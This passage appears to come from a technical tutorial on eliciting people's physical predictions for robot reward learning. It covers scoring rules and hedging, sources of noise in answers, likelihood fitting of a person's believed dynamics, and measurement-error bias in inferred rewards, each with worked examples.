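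Only the payment for the mean gives the labeller a reason to mention the slope, and the mean combines the slope with everything else. If a runaway cart is the outcome that matters, the researcher should ask for its probability separately.

### When the person has something at stake

Suppose Ben also gets a $10 bonus from his employer if the robot arrives safely. He loses the bonus if the robot falls, so a payment for predicting the fall works as insurance. If he values money by its square root, his best report under the quadratic rule rises from 0.35 to about 0.42, although he still believes the probability of a fall is 0.30.

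The binarized rule does not solve this problem, and in this example it makes it worse. Winning the prize is worth more to Ben when the robot has fallen and he has no bonus. Let v₁ be the value of winning in that case and v₀ its value when the robot arrives. His best report is

q = p·v₁ / [p·v₁ + (1 − p)·v₀]

v₁ is √10, or 3.16, and v₀ is √20 − √10, or 1.31. If p is 0.30, he should report 0.51. The list of choices gives the same answer. Someone with no bonus who believed 0.51 would make the same report. Similarly, Ana and Ben chose the same roads even though their beliefs and fears differed.

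*The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities* (Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, 1996) shows that if a researcher cannot observe what a person stands to gain or lose from an event, no payment scheme can guarantee that the person's choices will reveal how likely they think it is. *Probabilities and Beliefs* (Karni, 1996) explains that the usual theory calculates probabilities from bets by assuming that a prize has the same value to a person whatever happens. The axioms of rational choice don't imply this, so the calculated probabilities may not represent what the person believes.

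Randomized payment can remove some of this distortion. If the person has no stake in the event, v₁ equals v₀ and the formula reduces to q = p, whatever their attitude to risk. Schlag and colleagues report a proof that fixed sums of money cannot achieve this when the researcher does not know that attitude. If Ben does have a stake, such as a bonus, and the researcher controls it, the researcher can toss a coin to decide whether he receives the bonus or the payment for his prediction. He then never receives both, so he has no reason to use his prediction to insure against losing the bonus. The coin toss does not help when the stake is outside the researcher's control, for example if Ben owns the robot or his mother is waiting for the parcel.

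People may hedge less than the theory allows. *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides by Healy, lists two experiments that looked for hedging between tasks. One found none and the other found very little. Hope may be a bigger problem when labellers want a robot to succeed. Hope leads a labeller to understate the risk of a fall and hedging leads them to overstate it, so a labeller who does both could give an answer that looks sensible.

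When people predict their own performance, they may also like betting on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli, 2020) examines this preference for control. A Lunar Lander player who enjoys being in control might choose a bet on landing safely over a lottery with better odds, and their choices on the list would then overstate their confidence. Asking where the lander will drift with no keys pressed avoids this problem, because the player doesn't control the result.

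### Events that nobody will observe

A scoring rule can set a payment only once somebody knows what happened. But many of the most useful questions about robots concern events researchers would rather not cause, such as a fall from a cliff. Unobservable events are hard to bet on even in theory. *Unknowable states and choice-based definitions of subjective probabilities* (Karni, 2008) shows that choices cannot provide a foundation for prior probabilities when some possible states can never be known.

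Often the researcher can still run a few of the scenes. If people don't know which ones, any question might affect their pay, but the incentive shrinks in proportion to the share of scenes that count. If one scene in 20 counts and the prize stays at $10, a 10-point lie under the quadratic rule costs half a cent on average. The researcher also has to pick the scenes before seeing the answers. If the robot takes the cliff path only when labellers call it safe, labellers who exaggerate the danger will never be proved wrong.

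A simulator can provide an outcome for any scene, but paying people to match that outcome gives them a reason to predict the simulator instead of the real world. Someone who expects the simulator to make surfaces too slippery will report what they expect it to show, which may differ from what they think would happen on a real cliff.

Another approach scores people against each other. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted. For example, if 30% of labellers say that the robot would fall and the group had predicted 20%, that answer scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41. Saying that it would not fall scores log(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People also earn more for accurate predictions about the others. The reasoning is that people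 treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so they expect the rest of the group to underestimate how common it is. As Healy explains in *ExpEcon Methods*, honesty is then an equilibrium in a large group, meaning it is each person's best policy as long as everyone else is honest. However, people may not understand this or trust the others to be honest.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) draws on several related methods, including reciprocal scoring, which pays people to predict other people's forecasts. Such methods suit a researcher who wants the group's best judgement, but they work poorly for studying an individual's misconceptions, because a labeller who knows that their idea of gravity is unusual will earn more by reporting the usual one.

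### Choosing between flat pay and a scoring rule

Flat pay is the better starting point for short questions about what people expect at a glance. Researchers can pay everyone the same amount, tell them that no answer earns more than another, and ask what they expected when they made their choice. This avoids the confusion that Banko-Ferran and colleagues found, and it does not reward people for replacing their first impression with a calculation.

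A scoring rule is worth the trouble when labellers would otherwise skip the effort of answering carefully, or when they have a motive to mislead. It is suitable only if the researcher will observe the outcomes, or at least a random sample of them, and can remove any stake the labeller has in them. The list of choices is then the best option for a probability, and a fixed prize for a guess within a stated margin is best for a position. The payment details belong in the instructions, not beside the answer box.

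If it is still unclear whether to use a scoring rule or flat pay, the researcher can randomly assign labellers to one or the other in a pilot study. Some of the questions should have answers that the labellers already know. For example, the researcher can tell them that 2 in 10 trips on a simulated path end in a fall, then ask them for the chance of a fall. If labellers paid by the scoring rule answer 30% or 40% more often than those on flat pay do, the researcher should use flat pay.

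## Separating belief from noise in the answers

Ana thinks that 5 in 100 trips along the cliff path end in a fall, which is the true rate. Suppose a researcher asks her for the figure and she says 15. She is answering honestly, but perhaps the ledge looked narrower in the picture than it is, or her hand slipped on the slider. The system has already inferred from her choices that the product of probability and penalty is 3, so it divides 3 by 0.15 and infers a penalty of 20, when the real one is 60. Using the true rate, it then computes her expected loss on the cliff path as 0.05 × 20 = 1. That is less than the 2 units of time the inland road takes, so it sends the robot along the cliff, where her real expected loss is 3. A designer who had assumed that Ana's beliefs were correct, without asking her, would have correctly chosen the inland road.

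Answer noise is the difference between a person's reported prediction and their underlying belief. It comes from perception, calculation, hand movement, rounding or inattention. Some of it varies randomly between answers, and averaging removes it. The rest shifts answers in the same direction every time, so collecting more of them makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Even random noise can distort the penalty if the researcher averages at the wrong stage. Suppose Ana answers 2 half the time and 8 the other half. Her average answer is 5, which gives the correct penalty of 60. But if the system calculates a penalty for each answer, it gets 150 and 37.5, which average about 94. It should therefore average the answers before calculating the penalty.

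### Misjudging the scene

People can misjudge the scene before they predict anything. In *Estimating Intuitive Physical Parameters Using Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Intara and Gureckis showed people pairs of animations of falling balls that differed only in the strength of gravity, and asked which looked more natural. The chosen animation was later paired with a new one, so the choices gradually settled around the gravity that each person found natural. The median was 14.5 m/s², compared with 9.81 on Earth. These people may have believed that gravity is about 50% stronger than it is, or they may have been right about gravity and thought the ball was two-thirds of its intended size, which would have led to the same choices.

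In a follow-up, Intara and Gureckis asked each person how big the ball was and corrected for the answer. The median gravity was still too strong, at 2.8 times the correct value in a gym scene and 1.6 times in a desk scene. However, people's choices varied widely and were closer to random than when the same method measured the direction of gravity, so the result is weak evidence that people hold a false belief about gravity's strength.

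Perception can also be consistently biased. In *Perception of causality depends on sensory uncertainties and biases in collision events* (Maninger, Eicke-Kanani and colleagues, 2026), 32 people watched one object approach another and predicted the direction in which the second would move off. Their predictions were generally accurate but biased away from the horizontal and the vertical. Someone who answered the same question again would presumably show the same bias.

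### The noisy Newtonian model

For a ball moving across a table, the noisy Newtonian model that fitted most students' bucket placements works like this:

1. Start the imagined ball near its real position and heading, with a random error in each.
2. Move it forward a short distance according to the laws of motion, and nudge its direction slightly at random.
3. When it hits a wall, bounce it off at the correct angle plus another random error.
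4. Continue until it reaches the line where the person has to catch it, and record the place.
5. Repeat this many times. The spread of end points represents what the person expects.

The errors in step 1 are perceptual noise, and those in steps 2 and 3 are dynamic noise. A researcher might repeat the steps 500 times on a computer, but people seem to imagine far fewer runs. Collins and colleagues found, in their study of unfamiliar board games, that about five to seven simulated games per person best reproduced how much people's judgements varied. If Ana imagines six trips along the cliff, each with a 5% chance of a fall, she pictures no falls 74% of the time and one fall 23% of the time. She might then answer 0% or 17%, even though her belief about each trip is correct. If she imagines new trips each time she answers, this error averages out over repeated answers.

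Random errors can also push a final judgement in one direction. *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* (Smith, Hamrick and colleagues) describes a stable tower of blocks that people judge unstable because a small shift in almost any block would bring it down. Suppose a tower has five joints, and at each one a person is 84% sure that the upper part is balanced. If the errors at the joints are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.84⁵, or 42%, so the person says that the tower will fall. Even with a perfect understanding of balance, they would give the same wrong answer for most towers of this kind.

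*Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects* (Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, 2013) used the same idea to explain mistakes that psychologists had taken as proof that people use crude shortcuts. When two objects collide, the heavier one changes velocity less, however bouncy the collision. Yet people judge which object is heavier less accurately when the collision is less bouncy. Suppose a ball moving at 3 m/s hits a stationary ball twice as heavy. In a perfectly bouncy collision, their velocities change by 4 and 2 m/s, but in one with almost no bounce, they change by only 2.2 and 1.1 m/s. If people misjudge each change by half a metre per second, they are much more likely to pick the wrong ball as heavier in the second collision.

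### How bounces revealed the noise in imagined motion

Before their study of adjustable paddles, Smith and Vul tried to measure the two kinds of noise separately in *Sources of uncertainty in intuitive physics* (2013). Smith's thesis, *Principles underlying human physical prediction* (2015), reprints the experiment in full. On each of 648 trials, 52 students watched a ball cross part of a screen for two-thirds of a second before a cover hid it, then moved a fixed-size paddle to catch it. Behind the cover, the ball travelled 600, 800 or 1,000 pixels and bounced zero, one or two times. Students caught it on 69% of the easiest trials and 32% of the hardest, compared with 11% expected by chance.

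The experiment included bounces to separate dynamic noise from perceptual noise. If people misjudge the ball's heading but imagine its motion perfectly, a bounce mirrors their error without enlarging it, and they miss by about as much as on a straight path of the same length. If bounces make the answers more scattered, people must be adding noise as they imagine the motion.

This table shows how far the average answer shifted from the correct position towards the middle of the screen, as a share of the distance between those two points, and then the scatter (standard deviation) of the answers.

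| | 600 pixels hidden | 800 pixels hidden | 1,000 pixels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounces | 24%, 65 pixels | 44%, 76 pixels | 53%, 94 pixels |
| One bounce | 23%, 111 pixels | 60%, 115 pixels | 70%, 114 pixels |
| Two bounces | 41%, 115 pixels | 63%, 111 pixels | 84%, 121 pixels |

On the shortest path, a single bounce raised the scatter from 65 to 111 pixels. Smith and Vul then fitted several models to three quarters of the trials and tested them on the rest. The scores below show how much each model improved on a single bell curve for all the data, measured in log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes the answers more probable.

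| Model | Score on the remaining trials |
|---|---|
| Perceptual noise only | 2,197 |
| The correct answer, plus a typical error for each of the nine conditions | 2,326 |
| Dynamic noise only | 2,568 |
| Both kinds of noise | 2,588 |
| Upper limit, using the actual average and scatter of each trial | 3,259 |

Adding perceptual noise to dynamic noise barely improved the model's fit. The fitted error in the ball's starting position was small, and Smith and Vul could not tell whether people misjudged its heading, because more jitter along its path could account for much of the same scatter in the answers. The effect of a wrong heading grows in proportion to distance, while the effect of steady jitter grows with distance to the power of 1.5. Between 600 and 1,000 pixels, the first grows by a factor of 1.7 and the second by 2.2, which are hard to tell apart when answers vary so much.

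The model with both kinds of noise also predicted which trials people would find misleading. Among the longest trials with two bounces, its predictions correlated at 0.82 with people's average answers, compared with 0.45 for the model that used a typical error for each condition. It predicted the scatter of the answers less well and tended to overestimate it.

Noise alone could not explain why the answers moved towards the middle. Smith and Vul therefore assumed that people combine what they imagine with a prior, an expectation about where balls usually end up. If the imagined end points have standard deviation σ_sim, and the prior is a bell curve around the middle of the screen with standard deviation σ_prior, the best combined guess moves towards the middle by

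shift = σ_sim² / (σ_sim² + σ_prior²)

People rely more on the prior when they trust what they imagine less. If the prior has a spread of 150 pixels, their answers shift 31% of the way toward its mean when the imagined end points have a spread of 100 pixels, and 64% when that spread is 200 pixels.

On the hardest trials, if the ball arrives 300 pixels above the middle, an average shift of 84% toward the middle puts the answer only 48 pixels above the middle. A researcher who assumed no noise and no prior might conclude, however many answers they averaged, that people have strange ideas about bouncing, even though in the model, they know the correct laws.

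Smith and Vul considered other explanations for the shift. Students might have learned during the experiment that the ball never arrived in the top or bottom fifth of the screen. The shift did not grow over time, which makes slow learning unlikely, though students could have picked up the pattern in the first few trials. They might also have been slow to move the paddle, but then each position would have resembled the one before, and the correlation between successive positions was only 0.12 to 0.20. The prior remains the best explanation. Its source is unclear, but Smith and Vul suggest that it may come from games such as air hockey, in which players aim for a goal in the middle.

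### Shortcuts and simplified objects

Other researchers doubt that people run a complete simulation, even a noisy one. Some think people use a rule where one is enough and simulate the rest. *Integrating Simulation and Chain-of-thought Reasoning in Multimodal-Language Models For Physical Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier work in which this mixture saves mental effort while keeping predictions accurate. Others think people simulate a simplified version of the scene.

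*Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that people simplify objects in their minds. It reanalysed data from a 2023 experiment in which 178 people watched one irregular shape move towards another, which disappeared before the collision, and pressed a key when they thought the two had met. The videos came in pairs with identical motion and collision times, but the moving shape hit a hollow in one video and a bulge in the other. People responded 31 milliseconds earlier for the hollows than for the bulges, as if they had partly filled the hollows in, and random noise would not produce this difference.

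In a separate task, 50 people were also worse at noticing a small triangle added inside a hollow than one added to a bulge, so the effect is not limited to timing. An object moving at 1 metre per second travels about 3 cm in 31 milliseconds. A labeller judging whether a robot will fit a peg into a notch may therefore expect the peg to hit something that isn't there, even without holding a false belief about motion.

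Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people leave whole objects out of their mental simulations. In one experiment, 220 people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles, and on some trials they then said which of two positions an obstacle had been in. They were best at remembering obstacles that the ball would hit in a noisy simulation of its fall. In a second experiment, this held even for obstacles that made no difference to where the ball landed. This suggests that people add an obstacle to their simulation only when the imagined ball is about to reach it. This account keeps the noisy Newtonian model and changes only which objects it includes.

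*Human Causal Perception in a Cube-Stacking Task* (Bahr, Zetzsche and Maldonado, 2025) asked 33 people whether the upper of two stacked cubes would fall. The upper cube stays up if its centre is above the lower cube's square top face. For most people, the centre positions they judged stable formed roughly a square turned by 45 degrees, so they rejected stable stacks whose upper cube was centred near a corner. A safety margin alone would have produced a smaller square that wasn't turned.

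Perceptual noise explains some of this. Near a corner, a cube could slip off either of two sides, so a person who is 84% sure about each side is only 71% sure about both. But noise that is equal in all directions can only round the accepted area towards a circle. A true diamond would need another explanation, and 300 yes-or-no answers per person may not be enough to tell a diamond from a circle. Bahr and colleagues suggest that people imagine the stack being bumped. If so, participants were answering a slightly different question, which the researcher could fix by telling them that nothing touches the cubes.

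### Slips, round numbers and lapses

People can also make errors when they report a prediction. On a slider 300 pixels long, a slip of 9 pixels turns Ana's 5% into 8%, which is enough to put the robot on the wrong road. Slips in both directions cancel out over many answers, except near the ends of the scale. If Ana's hand were equally likely to miss by 10 points either way, she would report 15% or 0%, since she cannot go below 0%, and her answers would average 7.5% instead of 5%.

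Rounding is harder to remove, because a person who rounds 7 to 10 today will probably do so tomorrow. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari found that people in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey of older people, differed in how much they rounded. They proposed inferring how each person rounds from their answers to many questions, then treating every answer as a range.

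*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) extended the analysis to seven rounds of the survey between 2002 and 2014. In each round, about 4% to 6% of people used only 0, 50 and 100, or only 0 and 100. Most of the others gave answers no more precise than multiples of 10 or of 5. About half of all respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and about 5% did the reverse. These habits were fairly stable, with around 80% of people staying in the same rounding category or moving to a neighbouring one by the next round, two years later.

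An answer of 50 is especially hard to interpret. In 2014, a third of respondents gave it when asked for the chance that the stock market would rise over the next year. Some may have thought a rise and a fall were equally likely, but researchers have long suspected that others use 50 to mean "I have no idea".

Giustinelli and colleagues count someone as rounding to the nearest 5% only if the person has given at least two answers that precise. They would rather assume rounding that is too coarse than too fine, because a range that is too wide still contains the belief. Suppose Ana's other answers show that she rounds to the nearest 5% near the ends of the scale. Her answer of 5% then means a belief between 2.5% and 7.5%. This puts her penalty between 40 and 120 and her expected loss on the cliff path between 2 and 6, so the inland road is at least as good throughout the range. If she instead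 rounds to the nearest 10% and answers 10%, her belief is between 5% and 15%. Her expected loss is then between 1 and 3, which doesn't determine which road is better. The system can settle this by asking her only whether the chance of a fall is above or below 7.5%.

Some question formats force people to round. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a survey in India that asked people to show a probability by putting up to ten beans on a plate. This format is easy to understand, but Ana would have to choose between no beans and one. No beans would imply an infinite penalty for a fall, and one bean would imply a penalty of 30 and the wrong road. Asking how many of 1,000 trips end in a fall would let her answer more precisely.

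Random answers on a scale from 0 to 100 average 50, so even a few careless answers can shift a person's average. If Ana clicks at random on 10% of the questions and answers 5 on the rest, her average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5. The system then gives her a penalty of about 32 and again chooses the cliff path. Her median answer is still 5, so the median is safer when a few answers may be careless.

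Researchers also include questions with known answers. *Touching beliefs*, a study of survey questions on a touchscreen, included test questions about the chance that a river would dry up (0%) and the chance of picking a particular kind of ball (2 in 5, or 40%). Everyone answered the river question correctly, but answers to the ball question averaged 35% and varied widely. The survey also asked for the chance of going to market within two days and within two weeks, and about 9% of people gave inconsistent answers.

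A careful person should be able to pass an attention check whichever of the candidate beliefs they hold. Intara and Gureckis used a ball that slowly levitated while spinning, which looks wrong whatever a person thinks about the strength of gravity. A ball leaving a curved tube would be a bad choice, because it would remove the people whose misconception the researcher wants to study. Intara and Gureckis also dropped anyone whose two series of choices, which began from different values, did not cross within the first 20 trials. In their first experiment, their rules together removed 20 of the 50 participants. Some of those removed may have been careful people with vague ideas.

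### Measuring the noise

| Source of error | What repeated answers do | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the scene | Remove random errors but not a consistent misperception | Stating sizes and speeds, or asking about them |
| Noise while imagining the motion | Reduce the scatter but not a one-sided effect, as with the towers | A model of how the noise builds up |
| A prior about where things end up | Leave it unchanged | Mirrored and shifted scenes |
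| Hand movement | Remove slips, except near the ends of the scale | Trials with no hidden motion |
| Rounding | Leave most of it unchanged | Finer scales, and treating answers as ranges |
| Inattention | Leave a pull towards the middle of the scale | Check questions and medians |

Repeating a scene shows how much one person's answers vary when their belief has presumably stayed the same. If Ana's answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error of her average falls to 5 points after four answers and 2.5 after 16. Her belief of 5% is 2.5 points from the threshold, so even the average of 16 answers could still fall on the wrong side and lead to choosing the wrong road.

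The repeats have to be independent. People who recognize a scene may recall their last answer, so the researcher should spread repeats out and change irrelevant details such as colours. Chen and colleagues asked people to click ten times on each scene to show where the ball might land. Those clicks help show how unsure someone is, but if the person has misjudged where the ball starts, all ten will share the error.

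Trials with no hidden motion measure errors in seeing and marking the ball's position. The ball stays visible until it stops and then disappears, and the person marks where it was. Suppose the marks have a standard deviation of 20 pixels, compared with 65 when the ball's path is hidden. Variances of independent errors add, so predicting the motion contributes a standard deviation of √(65² − 20²), or about 62 pixels. Seeing and marking account for less than a tenth of the variance in the hidden-path trials. The trials with no hidden motion do not measure errors in judging the ball's heading, which the researcher can test by asking the person to point an arrow along its path.

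Mirrored scenes help expose a pull towards the middle. Suppose the correct answer is 300 pixels right of centre in one scene and 300 left in its mirror image, and a person answers 220 right and 180 left. The answers are 400 pixels apart instead of 600, so the pull has shrunk the distance between them by a third. Their midpoint is 20 pixels right of centre, which shows a separate habit of answering too far to the right.

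A person who underestimates how far balls roll sideways would also give answers that are too close together. To tell this belief from a prior that balls end up in the middle of the screen, the researcher can move the whole scene, including the walls, 200 pixels to the right. Someone with the false belief will move their answer by the same amount, while someone with the prior will move it by less.

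A researcher can also estimate the noise in one task and keep it fixed when studying answers to another. Chen and colleagues set the noise for their simulated ball using people's judgments of how likely the ball was to hit particular obstacles, then used those settings to predict what other people would remember. This makes it harder to fit the model to a surprising answer by changing the noise.

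When each person answers only a few questions, the researcher can use other people's answers to help estimate that person's beliefs. But averaging everyone's answers can hide differences between people. In the experiment by Bahr and colleagues, most people wrongly rejected stable stacks near the corners. Most of those who got the corners right made mistakes near the middle of the sides, so an average of the two patterns would describe neither group.

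Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each person's estimate some of the way towards the group average. If people's beliefs differ from the group average by a typical amount τ, and one answer misses the person's belief by a typical amount σ, the average of a person's n answers gets the weight

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the group average gets the rest. Suppose the labellers' average belief about the cliff path is 15%, and τ and σ are both 10 points. If Ana answers 5% once, her answer gets a weight of one half, so the estimate of her belief is 10% and the robot takes the wrong road. If she answers four times and averages 5%, the weight rises to 0.8 and the estimate falls to 7%, which is just low enough to send the robot inland.

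Partial pooling reduces the overall error across labellers, but it distorts the estimates most for people with unusual beliefs, who may be the ones the researcher most wants to find. If the labellers form two groups, such as one near 5% and another near 30%, a model that allows for two groups will pull Ana's estimate towards those of the people who agree with her.

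## Fitting a dynamics model and using it to infer rewards

People answer prediction queries with distances, times and probabilities for particular scenes. To use these answers in reward learning, a researcher has to turn them into a model of what the person expects, including in scenes the queries didn't cover.

The usual tool is the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under a given set of assumptions. Let φ stand for the unknown quantities in the person's internal dynamics model, such as the strength of gravity. Let f(q,φ) be the answer that the model implies for question q, and let σ be the typical size of the answer noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood of n answers y₁ to yₙ is

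log L(φ,σ) = −n log σ − Σ [yᵢ − f(qᵢ,φ)]² / (2σ²) + a constant

The best φ brings the implied answers as close as possible to the real ones. A larger σ makes each miss count for less, but the first term penalizes a larger σ, which prevents the fit from attributing every miss to noise.

Suppose a person clicks 16 times to show where a ball will land after rolling off the 1.25 m ledge at 2 m/s. The clicks average 1.25 m with a spread of 0.2 m, so the standard error of the average is 0.2/√16, or 0.05 m. For this ledge and speed, the landing distance d is √(10/g), so g = 10/d². The best estimate of the person's belief about g is therefore 10/1.25², or 6.4 m/s². The 95% range for the average click is about 1.15 to 1.35 m, which gives a range for g of about 5.5 to 7.5. With the true value of 10, the ball would land at 1.0 m, which is five standard errors from the average click. The clicks are about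 270,000 times less probable if the person believes g is 10 than if they believe it is 6.4.

This calculation assumes that the researcher knows how fast the person thinks the ball is moving. If the researcher's estimate of that believed speed is uncertain by 5%, the range for g widens to about 5.0 to 8.2, and more clicks won't narrow it much.

A bell curve also gives too much influence to careless answers. If one of the 16 clicks had landed at 5 m instead of near the others, the average would rise to about 1.48 m and the estimate of g would drop to 4.5. A common remedy is to assume that the person clicks at random with a small probability λ, anywhere on a scale of width W. The probability of each answer is then

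(1 − λ) × (the bell curve) + λ/W

Under this formula, the stray click is most likely a lapse, so it hardly changes the estimate. Other kinds of answers need other noise models. For probabilities, a researcher can put the bell curve on the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which keeps it between 0% and 100%. For a ball that bounces several times, the researcher can run the noisy Newtonian model many times for each candidate φ and use the distribution of simulated end points in place of the bell curve.

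### When the model is wrong

The formula finds the best φ within the researcher's chosen family of models, even if the person's belief lies outside that family. Suppose the person who clicked on the ledge has the cartoon belief that the ball travels straight out for 0.125 seconds and then falls under normal gravity. A model that can vary only gravity still fits the clicks on the 1.25 m ledge perfectly, so the researcher can't detect the mistake from those clicks.

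The researcher then collects 16 clicks on a 5 m ledge, with a mean of 2.25 m and the same spread, and fits gravity to both sets of clicks.

| | 1.25 m ledge | 5 m ledge | 20 m ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person expects | 1.25 m | 2.25 m | 4.25 m |
| Gravity fitted to the lower ledge only (6.4 m/s²) | 1.25 m | 2.50 m | 5.00 m |
| Gravity fitted to both ledges (7.6 m/s²) | 1.15 m | 2.30 m | 4.60 m |

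The extra data narrow the 95% range to about 7.0 to 8.2, which excludes 10, the gravity this person believes in. The model now misses the lower ledge by two standard errors and the higher ledge by one, which suggests that gravity isn't the only thing the person has wrong. If it were, a misfit this large would occur about one time in 40.

Adding an unknown delay before the fall solves the problem. With both ledges, the best fit is a delay of 0.125 seconds and a gravity of 10, with a range of about 7.7 to 13.5. The range is wider because the same clicks are used to estimate two numbers. Clicks from the lower ledge alone would not be enough to estimate both.

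Asking about only a few situations is risky, as the last column of the table shows. From 20 m, the model fitted to one ledge is wrong by 75 cm, although it fitted the original answers exactly. A researcher can test for this by fitting the model to all but one of the scenes and predicting the answers to the remaining one. The scenes should also cover the situations in which the robot will work.

With a very flexible model, such as a neural network, researchers don't have to choose a family in advance, but clicks on two ledges barely constrain the model's predictions for a third. Researchers can instead start from the real dynamics and penalize departures from them. This works well if people are mostly right, but it makes them look well informed about situations they weren't asked about.

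### Adding the preference data

Suppose a robot rolls parcels off the same 1.25 m ledge, and a labeller compares clips that stop as the parcel leaves the edge. The labeller most prefers clips in which the parcel leaves at 1.6 m/s. At that speed a parcel lands 0.8 m away, so a system that assumes the labeller knows the physics will infer that the labeller wants parcels to land there. But a labeller who believes gravity is 6.4 m/s² expects the parcel to land 1.0 m away. The robot should therefore aim for 1.0 m, which takes a speed of 2 m/s.

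In this two-step estimation, the researcher first fits the labeller's beliefs and then plugs them into the model of choice. When a task takes many steps, the second step also involves planning. For each candidate reward function, the researcher uses the soft Bellman equation with the fitted dynamics to compute the labeller's value for each behaviour, then keeps the reward function that makes the choices most probable. Reddy and colleagues also fitted the internal dynamics model first, but they fitted it to actions on tasks with known rewards.

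Bonhomme and Denis (2023), in *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters*, studied how expected income affects household spending in Italy. They first turned each person's survey answers about next year's earnings into a bell curve, then used its mean and variance to help explain the household's spending. Among 768 households surveyed twice, a 1% difference in current income went with a 0.58% difference in spending when they left beliefs out, and a 0.44% difference when they included the mean belief. So part of the apparent response to current income was a response to expected income.

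The standard errors for those regressions treat the fitted beliefs as exact, as Bonhomme and Denis point out. In the parcel example, this would make the result look more certain than it is. Suppose the researcher estimates the favourite speed from the choices with a standard error of 0.05 m/s. If the researcher treats the fitted value of g, 6.4, as exact, the 95% range for the labeller's target is 0.94 to 1.06 m. Including the uncertainty about g widens it to 0.90 to 1.10 m. A simple way to include this uncertainty is to draw many values of g from the range that fits the predictions, repeat the second step with each, and report the spread of the results.

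The alternative is joint estimation, which looks for the beliefs and rewards that together make all the data most probable:

log L(φ,σ,r) = log L(predictions | φ,σ) + log L(choices | φ,r)

The same φ appears in both terms. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022), a review of such methods in economics, describes this as the usual likelihood estimator with expectations as some of the data. The range for r automatically reflects uncertainty about φ, because it allows for every φ that fits reasonably well.

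If the choices provide no separate information about φ, the two methods give the same best estimates. With only the clips that stop at the edge, any value of gravity can explain the favourite speed with a suitable target, so the clicks alone determine gravity.

The methods give different answers once the choices can contradict the predictions. Suppose the labeller also compares clips that show the parcel landing, and these choices put the favourite landing place at 1.10 m, with a standard error of 0.05 m. As a compromise, joint estimation moves the target to about 1.05 m and lowers the believed gravity from 6.4 to 6.0, so that a parcel leaving at a little over 1.6 m/s would reach the new target.

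This helps if the choice model is right, because every piece of data improves every estimate, but if the model is wrong, its errors also distort the estimated beliefs. For example, the labeller may like parcels to land at 1.10 m in the full clips because they then come to rest label upwards, which has nothing to do with gravity. Preference data are also usually far more plentiful than predictions. With 10,000 choices and 16 clicks, the choices dominate the sum, and the fit will match the clicks less well if that helps explain a small quirk in the choices.

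The two-step method with repeated draws is therefore safer when a researcher trusts the prediction data more than the choice model. Running joint estimation as well is worthwhile, because if it moves φ well outside the range estimated from the predictions, either the choice model is wrong or people don't choose based on the beliefs they report.

### Why noisy beliefs bias the reward

Repeated draws help a researcher report a reward's uncertainty, but they don't correct a bias that arises from pooling many labellers. Suppose all the labellers give a fall from the cliff path a penalty of 20, but their beliefs about its probability differ, with an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For each labeller, the researcher finds the break-even detour, the length at which the labeller picks each road half the time. This length equals the believed probability times 20. If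 the researcher could plot the detours against the labellers' actual beliefs, the points would lie on a line through zero with a slope of 20.

The researcher has only reported beliefs, though, and these include answer noise that also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The noise spreads the points out sideways without changing the detours, so the best line through them is flatter. If τ is the standard deviation of the real beliefs and σ that of the noise, the slope becomes

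20 × τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 10

The line still passes through the average labeller, who puts the chance of a fall at 15% and has a break-even detour of 3, so it now meets the vertical axis at 1.5 instead of zero. The system would infer that people mind falls half as much as they do, and that they would spend 1.5 units of time to avoid the cliff path even if falling were impossible. Adding more labellers would make both estimates more precise but would not correct them. Noise shrinks the estimated penalty here, whereas it inflated Ana's because the system divided by each of her varying answers.

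A second report from each labeller can correct the slope. Call the two reports r₁ and r₂. The corrected estimate is

slope = Cov(detour, r₂) / Cov(r₁, r₂)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities vary together. If the errors in the two reports are independent, they don't contribute to either covariance. With probabilities written as fractions, the top is 20 × 0.01 and the bottom is 0.01, so the slope is 20 again. This is a use of instrumental variables, a standard tool in economics. Averaging the two reports and using the average in the ordinary way would help less, raising the slope only from 10 to about 13.

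*Just Ask Them Twice* (2023), a paper on survey questions about hypothetical choices, notes that repeated questions can help control for errors caused by inattention, misunderstanding or lack of effort. But people often misunderstand, round or misperceive the scene in the same way both times. If half the noise variance is the same in both reports, the corrected slope falls to about 13. The second question should therefore be asked later and in a different form. For example, the first could ask how many of 100 trips end in a fall, and the second how many trips the robot will make before it falls.

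The correction also needs a reasonable number of labellers. Dong and Millimet (2023), in *Embrace the Noise*, point out that instrumental variables also give a biased estimate, although the bias vanishes as the data grow, and argue that ignoring measurement error is sometimes acceptable. With 20 labellers in the cliff example, the corrected estimate would typically be about 6 above or below the true penalty of 20. That is still better than the uncorrected estimate, which is 10 too low, but less noisy reports would need less correction.

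Another approach treats each labeller's real belief as an unknown in the joint likelihood and estimates the noise from the spread of repeated answers. This requires a noise model. Bonhomme and Denis checked their results under one in which people imagine a limited number of possible futures and report the share in which something happens. The estimates barely changed, but Bonhomme and Denis warn that other kinds of error could matter more.

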